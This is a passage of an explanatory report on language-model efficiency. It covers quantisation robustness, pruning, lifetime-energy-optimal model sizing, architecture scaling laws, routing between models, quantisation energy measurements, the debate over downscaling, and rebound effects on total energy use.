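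### Does longer training make models fragile?

The Pythia formula implies that quantisation will become less useful as developers train on more text. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) dispute this in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. They argue that earlier studies did not separate the effect of the amount of text from that of the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Developers lower this rate towards the end of training, so a model trained on more text has often also reached a lower learning rate.

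Some developers keep the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only at the end, which separates the effect of the learning rate from that of training length. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, was trained this way on about 11 trillion tokens. After an early rise, its quantisation error stayed fairly level for trillions of tokens, then jumped when the learning rate fell. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on different amounts of data, from about 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. Its quantisation error after the final drop in learning rate was similar each time.

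Their explanation is that a lower learning rate leads the model to a solution where small changes to the weights raise the loss more steeply. Higher learning rates reduced the quantisation error, sometimes without raising the loss before quantisation. Averaging the weights of several versions of a model also helped. Longer training therefore need not make a model harder to compress, although the controlled experiments used much smaller models than those used in practice. Tolerance of quantisation is also a poor measure of how many weights a model uses, because changing the learning rate can alter that tolerance without changing the number of weights.

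### Removable and unused

A layer may still do something even if removing it doesn't lower a test score. The test may not depend on it, or the layer may lower the loss without changing which answers the model picks. A model can also be damaged without its loss getting worse. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) compares internal features, patterns of activity that a separate program detects, before and after quantisation. Gupta and colleagues cite a case in which quantising Gemma 2 2B to 7 bits degraded 18.7% of its active features, although the model became slightly better at predicting text.

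Removing parts one at a time can also miss those that back each other up. If two layers do the same job, deleting either one does no harm, so both look unused, but deleting both would cause a failure. Retraining after removal can hide a layer's role too, because the remaining layers can learn the missing work. The pruned Llama model scored 0.9% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, which shows that the full model had relied on the missing layers. Its score of 51.5% after fine-tuning measures how well a smaller network can do the task.

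Some weights may help a model learn but be unnecessary afterwards. In Song and Ye's experiments, models with spare capacity memorised faster than smaller models that also had enough room. Numerical precision may likewise matter more during training than afterwards. According to *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, weights late in training often change only beyond the third or fourth decimal place. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, too few to record such small changes, but a finished model can often work well with 4-bit weights.

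Comparing a pruned large model with a small one that needs the same computation directly tests whether the extra weights were useful. If they had contributed nothing at any stage, the pruned model should be no better. *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* (2026) compared image models from one family and found that pruned versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters outperformed unpruned ones with 2 and 5 billion. The larger image models also tolerated more pruning. For Qwen3 models that turn text into numerical representations, a larger size helped inconsistently.

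## Choosing a model size when energy and accuracy both matter

Compute-optimal training reaches a given loss with the fewest training operations, but it does not account for the energy the finished model will use to answer questions, which can be many times the energy used in training.

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes et al., 2024) counts the computation needed to use a model as well as to train it. It keeps the Chinchilla formula for loss but minimises 6ND + 2NT, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and T is the number of tokens the model processes in use over its lifetime. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects 10 trillion tokens of use. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text, and then using it, would take 28% fewer operations in total.

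### Lifetime energy

Replacing operations with joules gives

lifetime energy = c × 6ND + e × Nᵏ × T

where c is the energy per training operation and e × Nᵏ is the energy per generated token. T now counts only generated tokens, so the formula suits short prompts.

Suppose the developer makes the model 1% smaller. To keep the loss the same, the training text has to grow by about r percent, where

r = (α × A/N^α) ÷ (β × B/D^β)

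Training energy then rises by r − 1 percent, while the energy for answering questions falls by k percent. Shrinking the model saves energy until the two changes cancel out:

(r − 1) × training energy = k × serving energy

If nobody uses the model, serving energy is zero and r is 1, which is the compute-optimal condition. With more use, r has to be higher. Since r rises as the model gets smaller and the training text gets longer, heavy use favours a smaller model trained on more text.

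### Three serving volumes

The table below applies this to a target loss of 2.024. The compute-optimal model for that loss has about 33 billion parameters and 630 billion training tokens. The training estimate uses the same hardware assumptions as before. The serving estimate uses Wang and colleagues' measurement of 0.14 joules per token for an 8-billion-parameter model, and a k of 0.84 from the power law fitted to single-chip measurements. Both estimates include 10% for data-centre overhead.

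| Tokens served | Best size | Training tokens | Training energy | Serving energy | Total | Total for the 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 27B | 770 billion | 63 MWh | 12 MWh | 74 MWh | 76 MWh |
| 1 trillion | 16B | 1.6 trillion | 79 MWh | 77 MWh | 156 MWh | 201 MWh |
| 10 trillion | 9.6B | 5.9 trillion | 170 MWh | 499 MWh | 669 MWh | 1,458 MWh |

At 500 tokens per answer, the three volumes correspond to 200 million, 2 billion and 20 billion answers. Choosing the best size saves less than 2% of lifetime energy at the lowest volume, 23% at the middle one and 54% at the highest. At the highest volume, training takes almost three times as much energy as for the compute-optimal model, but serving takes about a third as much.

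Multiplying the energy per token by ten has the same effect on the best model size as multiplying the number of tokens by ten. A model that runs mostly for one user at a time uses more energy per token than one on a busy server, so it should be smaller if both generate the same amount of text.

The next table shows how the best size depends on the energy exponent. The first row minimises operations, as Sardana and colleagues did. The other rows use 0.14 joules per token at 8 billion parameters.

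| Basis | 100 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations only | 31B | 22B | 13B |
| Energy, k = 1 | 25B | 15B | 9.3B |
| Energy, k = 0.84 | 27B | 16B | 9.6B |
| Energy, k = 0.5 | 30B | 20B | 11B |

With a lower exponent, large models use less energy, so there is less reason to shrink them. The best size changes by less than 10% between exponents of 0.84 and 1. The saving is more sensitive to the exponent. At 10 trillion tokens, it falls from 62% with an exponent of 1 to 32% with an exponent of 0.5.

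Choosing a model size by counting operations instead of energy leads to larger models because it assumes that an operation takes the same energy in training and in use. Under the assumptions here, generating a token with an 8-billion-parameter model takes 1.8 times the energy of training on one, although it takes a third of the operations. Sardana and colleagues found a similar effect for money. They assumed that chips run at 50% of peak speed in training but only 1% when generating text. For 2 trillion tokens of use, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model needed 1.3% more operations than the best alternative of equal quality but cost 36% more.

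### How far to trust the small end

The best model for 10 trillion tokens has about 610 training tokens per parameter, far above the ratios researchers usually use to fit the Chinchilla formula. To test such high ratios, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. Loss kept falling up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and up to 1,000 for the larger models trained that far, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios predicts. The formula therefore overstates how much a small model gains from very long training, and the true optimum is probably a somewhat larger model.

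Choosing a larger model as a precaution adds little to lifetime energy use. At 10 trillion tokens, a 13-billion-parameter model would need only 2.5 trillion training tokens and use 11% more energy over its lifetime than the 9.6-billion-parameter one. No model below about 4.8 billion parameters could reach the target loss, however long it trained.

Qwen3 8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than in any row of the table. By the same formula, its design would minimise lifetime energy if people generated about 150 trillion tokens with it. The Qwen Team may have had other reasons for choosing a small model, which also fits on cheaper hardware and answers faster.

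The calculation also assumes that models with the same loss write answers of the same length. If the 9.6-billion-parameter model needed 2.6 times as many tokens per answer as the 33-billion-parameter one, it would lose its whole advantage at the highest volume. This could happen with models that reason at length, because their answer lengths differ by more than a factor of 2.6.

### Changing the shape of a model

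Before training a model, developers rarely know how much people will use it. For this reason, Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, consider the approach of Sardana and colleagues impractical. They instead fix the number of parameters and training tokens, and look for a model shape that generates text faster without raising the loss.

Their law multiplies the best loss for a given N and D by two correction factors:

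L = L_best × (a₀ + a₁ log x + a₂/x) × (b₀ + b₁ log m + b₂/m)

Here x is the model's width divided by √N, and m is the number of feed-forward weights divided by the number of attention weights. Each factor gives a U-shaped curve, so loss rises if the model is too narrow or too wide, or has too many or too few attention weights relative to feed-forward weights. Sharing keys and values between attention heads had no such regular effect on loss, so Bian and colleagues left it out of the formula and tried the possible settings one by one. They also kept the number of layers fixed at each model size.

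Researchers trained more than 200 models with 80 million to 3 billion parameters. They fitted a scaling law for choosing a model's shape to the small models and tested it on larger ones. At 1 billion parameters, the shape chosen using the law has about equal numbers of feed-forward and attention weights, whereas Llama 3.2 1B has 4.8 times as many feed-forward weights. The chosen shape had a lower loss than the Llama shape (2.782 versus 2.803) and a higher average score across nine tests (57.0% versus 54.9%).

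Bian and colleagues chose a second set of models for speed as well. The 3-billion-parameter version generated up to 42% more tokens per second than the Llama 3.2 3B design and scored slightly higher (62.6% against 61.9%). It is wider, and seven attention heads, rather than three, share each set of keys and values. The researchers trained both designs on the same 100 billion tokens to make the comparison fair, so the result doesn't show that their model beats the one Meta released.

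Bian and colleagues measured speed rather than energy. If the chip's power stayed the same, 42% more tokens per second would mean 30% less energy per token. This is a large saving for a change that barely affects the loss, and a developer could combine it with a better choice of model size. However, the law's coefficients change with model size. A fit to 1-billion-parameter models alone predicted the 3-billion-parameter results better than a fit that included much smaller models. Bian and colleagues have not tested the law on larger models or on mixture-of-experts designs.

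### Choosing among existing models

Most people who use AI models pick from thousands of existing ones rather than train their own, and many pick one that is larger than they need. *Small is Sufficient* (da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much energy better choices could save worldwide. It plots the scores of published models against their size for tasks such as text generation, translation, speech recognition and image classification. In most cases, scores rise steeply with size at first and then level off. The best speech recognition model, for example, is 14 times the size of an alternative but scores only 7.8% better.

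For each task, the researchers keep the models that score within 5% of the best, then pick the one with the highest score per parameter. For some tasks, no smaller model meets this limit, so they accept a larger drop. In mathematical reasoning, for example, their choice scores 18.2 and the best model scores 22.3.

On average, the selected models used 65.8% less energy than the highest-scoring ones and scored 3.9% lower. If everyone switched to the selected models, the estimated saving would be 27.8% of the energy that models use worldwide, or 31.9 terawatt-hours in 2025. This percentage is smaller because many people already use small models. Average scores would rise by 4%, since some popular models are larger and worse than the selected ones. If everyone switched to the highest-scoring models instead, energy use would rise by 111%.

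These worldwide figures rest on several rough assumptions. da Silva Barros and colleagues used downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face to estimate how often people use each model, although one download can lead to a single test or to millions of requests. For closed models, they used website visits and outside estimates of model size. Where possible, they measured the energy use of two models per task. They estimated the rest with power laws whose exponents range from 0.27 to 0.84.

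Some of the measurements also look too high. An 8-billion-parameter model used 8,035 joules on a prompt asking for a 50-token story. At 0.14 joules per token, 50 tokens would take 7 joules. Even allowing for an older chip that handles one request at a time, much of the measured energy probably went into something other than generating text, such as loading the model. Such overheads make the energy use of small and large models look more similar, which could explain the low exponents. The finding that many users could switch to a smaller model is better supported than the terawatt-hour estimate.

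### Testing models on one's own task

Published scores and energy figures can narrow the choice, but they come from other people's questions and hardware. A user with a regular task can measure both directly:

1. Decide the lowest acceptable accuracy and the longest acceptable wait for an answer.
2. Start with small models and add larger ones until at least one meets the accuracy floor.
3. Run each candidate on a few hundred typical questions, using the intended hardware and the usual number of simultaneous requests. Record the energy, the number of tokens and which answers are right.
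4. Among the models that meet both limits, choose the one with the lowest energy per correct answer.

A few hundred questions are enough to reveal large differences in accuracy but not small ones. With 400 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, recommend that researchers start with small, open models and test the whole method on a benchmark built for the task. They mainly want others to be able to repeat a study, which is easier with a model that anyone can download and keep. They also distrust general benchmarks, partly because developers can choose which tests and competitors to report.

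*The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures energy per token on a fully loaded server, as *Where Do the Joules Go?* does, and multiplies it by the model's average answer length to get the average energy per answer. Answer length varies by model. Mistral Large's answers were 36% longer on average than those of Mixtral 8x7B.

Chung and colleagues also show that parameter counts and a chip's rated power are poor substitutes for measuring energy use. In large batches, Phi-3 Small (7 billion parameters) can use less energy than Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) because the smaller model's KV cache takes up three times as much memory. Estimates based on rated power were up to 4.1 times the measured energy.

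It makes sense to choose the model before tuning the serving software. *Attention to Detail* (2026) tested several vLLM settings and found that the choice of model largely determined which combinations of energy, speed and accuracy were possible, and that no single setting was best for every task. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) likewise found that, on portable devices, picking a smaller or more efficient model saved more energy than switching between two 4-bit formats.

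### Sending easy questions to small models

Users with a mix of easy and hard questions can use a router, a program that reads each question and decides which model should answer it, instead of choosing a single model. This could save a lot of energy. In one example from *Measured Joules, Learned Routes* (Siddiqui, Rojas and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5 0.5B and DeepSeek-R1 8B both solved a school mathematics problem, but Qwen used 82 joules and DeepSeek used 2,864. Llama 3.1 8B used 638 joules and got it wrong.

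It is hard to know in advance which model will succeed. Siddiqui and colleagues ran nine models on about 3,000 questions, recorded each model's accuracy and GPU energy use, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose among them. They then compared the trained model with other methods on 913 new questions.

| Method | Accuracy | Energy per question |
|---|---|---|
| Their router | 60.9% | 1,692 J |
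| UniRoute, an earlier router | 61.8% | 2,192 J |
| Qwen2.5 7B for every question | 64.0% | 282 J |
| Router based on similar past questions | 79.0% | 3,698 J |
| Fixed mid-sized model | 79.1% | 4,128 J |

Siddiqui and colleagues' router used 23% less energy than UniRoute at nearly the same accuracy. But sending every question to Qwen2.5 7B gave better results than either router and used a sixth of the energy of their router. They point out that Qwen2.5 7B answered only 26% of the questions correctly on BBH, a reasoning test, so it would be a poor choice for reasoning tasks. At high accuracy, the router based on similar past questions matched the fixed mid-sized model with 10% less energy. None of the totals include the energy the routers themselves used.

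*GreenServ* (2026) reports that a router that keeps learning as it works used 31% less energy and had 22% higher accuracy than its fixed baselines. In the tests by Siddiqui and colleagues, an adapted version of this router used about as much energy as Qwen2.5 7B but answered only 56.7% of the questions correctly. A router's reported saving therefore depends heavily on what it is compared with, and the fairest comparison is with the best single model.

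Energy use also depends on how the models work together. *Green LLM Techniques in Action* (2026) tested several methods for business applications. Sending simple prompts to a small model and complex ones to a large model reduced energy use. Having the two models discuss each question increased energy use by more than 450%, mostly because they exchanged several messages and the small model sometimes wrote far too much.

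### Using fewer weights or fewer bits

Mixture-of-experts models use less energy than dense models of similar total size, by a factor of about 3.6 in the earlier Qwen3 comparison on a B200, but the saving may be much smaller on small devices. Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?*, ran OLMoE, which has 1.3 billion active and 6.9 billion total parameters, on a small Nvidia computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. OLMoE filled the memory and used 2.1 times as much energy per token as the dense Llama 3.2 1B. On a laptop, it was only 10% slower than the Llama model, but the researchers did not measure energy there. They blame the size of the full model, the work of calling up different experts and the KV cache, rather than the step that chooses the experts, which took less than 9% of the computing time in the expert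 layers on the small computer. They did not compare accuracy, so OLMoE might still give better answers for its energy.

Quantisation should save energy because the chip reads fewer bits for each weight. *Towards Green AI* (2026) notes that most earlier evaluations measured its effect on accuracy and memory but not on energy. Measurements of energy vary widely. *Where Do the Joules Go?* compared 8-bit with 16-bit versions of several models on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips:

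| Batch size | Comparisons where 8-bit used less energy | Median change in energy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 0 of 7 | +30% |
| 17 to 64 | 6 of 13 | +1% |
| 65 to 256 | 11 of 12 | −11% |

The chip has to do extra work to convert numbers between formats. In small batches, that work outweighed the savings, but in large batches the chip could use its faster 8-bit arithmetic.

The extra work can be far greater with other formats. *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) tested code models that repair faulty programs, and every quantised version used more energy than the original. One 4-bit method raised energy use by 40% to 321%, and a 3-bit method by up to 1,524%. Energy use closely followed running time. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, also found that energy use is more closely related to speed than to accuracy. It concludes that simplifying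 a model usually saves energy and preserves most of its accuracy. A quick speed test on the intended hardware is therefore a good first check, since a quantised model that runs more slowly than the original will probably not save energy.

### Is growth wasteful?

*Position*, the 2025 paper in favour of "downscaling", argues that the field should stop relying on ever larger models. It reasons that carbon emissions from training grow in proportion to both parameters and training text, while performance improves very slowly. By its calculation, a 10% improvement takes 3.3 times the emissions. (The paper gives this as 329% more, but 3.29 times is 229% more.)

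Under the Chinchilla formula, a 10% reduction in loss takes much more energy. Starting from the 8-billion-parameter example model, that reduction requires about 250 times the training energy. The extra energy may still be worthwhile, because accuracy can rise steeply as loss falls over that range.

As an alternative, *Position* proposes pruning a large model into several small ones, training each on carefully chosen text for one field, and combining their answers. Using two fitted formulas, it predicts that eight or more 1-billion-parameter models cut from Llama 3 8B would outperform the original without using more resources. The paper does not test this prediction, and one of the formulas comes from research on image networks. Pruning experiments also give reason to doubt it. Llama 3.1 8B lost much of its ability in mathematics when researchers removed a quarter of its layers, even after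 fine-tuning, and this plan would remove seven eighths of the weights for each small model.

The case for smaller models is stronger when the choice is between existing models. Sudhi and colleagues, Yang and Armour, and da Silva Barros and colleagues all found that smaller models could replace some larger ones with little or no loss of accuracy. On tasks where this is true, using the larger model wastes energy.

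Larger models still do better on other tasks, especially those that depend on obscure facts. *Position* acknowledges this in a section on opposing views. It cites experiments by Jin and colleagues in which models began to lose facts once pruning had removed more than 30% of their weights, but could still learn from examples in a prompt after losing 60% to 70%. It adds that small models often struggle with complex reasoning and with tasks that draw on several fields. A small model can look up some of the missing facts, though reading the documents also takes energy.

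Small models often depend on large ones. *Position* lists distillation among the reasons for small models' success, and its plan begins with a large model. If developers trained only small models, they would lose a source of training material for the next generation. This doesn't justify the energy used by every large model, but one large model can be used to train many small ones, so its training energy can be spread over all their uses. The evidence therefore supports using the smallest model that is good enough for each task, but it doesn't show that small models would keep improving at the same rate if developers stopped training large ones.

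### When savings lead to more use

Lower energy per answer reduces total energy use only if the number of answers doesn't grow enough to cancel the saving. Economists call growth in use caused by greater efficiency a rebound effect. When it exceeds the original saving, they call it Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

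The 27.8% saving estimated in *Small is Sufficient* assumes that people would not make more requests as a result. A 39% increase in requests would cancel it. Sardana and colleagues also assume that demand does not depend on a model's size, but they note that smaller models of the same quality might attract more use because they answer faster. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) begins to include demand, with a formula for the amount of training data that maximises profit when energy has a price and more accurate models attract more users. So far the formula covers only a model that fits a straight line, which is much too simple to guide the design of a language model.

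*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) predicts that developers will spend future efficiency gains on longer reasoning and wider use. Past trends are compatible with this. According to *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), the workload of data centres grew by 340% while their total energy use grew by 20% to 70%, which means that energy use per unit of work fell by 61% to 73%. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites a similar case at Meta, where electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains because the company found new uses for AI.

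Neither example shows how much of the growth came from efficiency gains. Demand for computing might have grown almost as fast without them, and total energy use would then have been much higher. To measure the rebound, researchers would need to compare similar services where the energy or price per answer fell by different amounts. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a literature review, found that research on these wider effects is limited and mostly conceptual.
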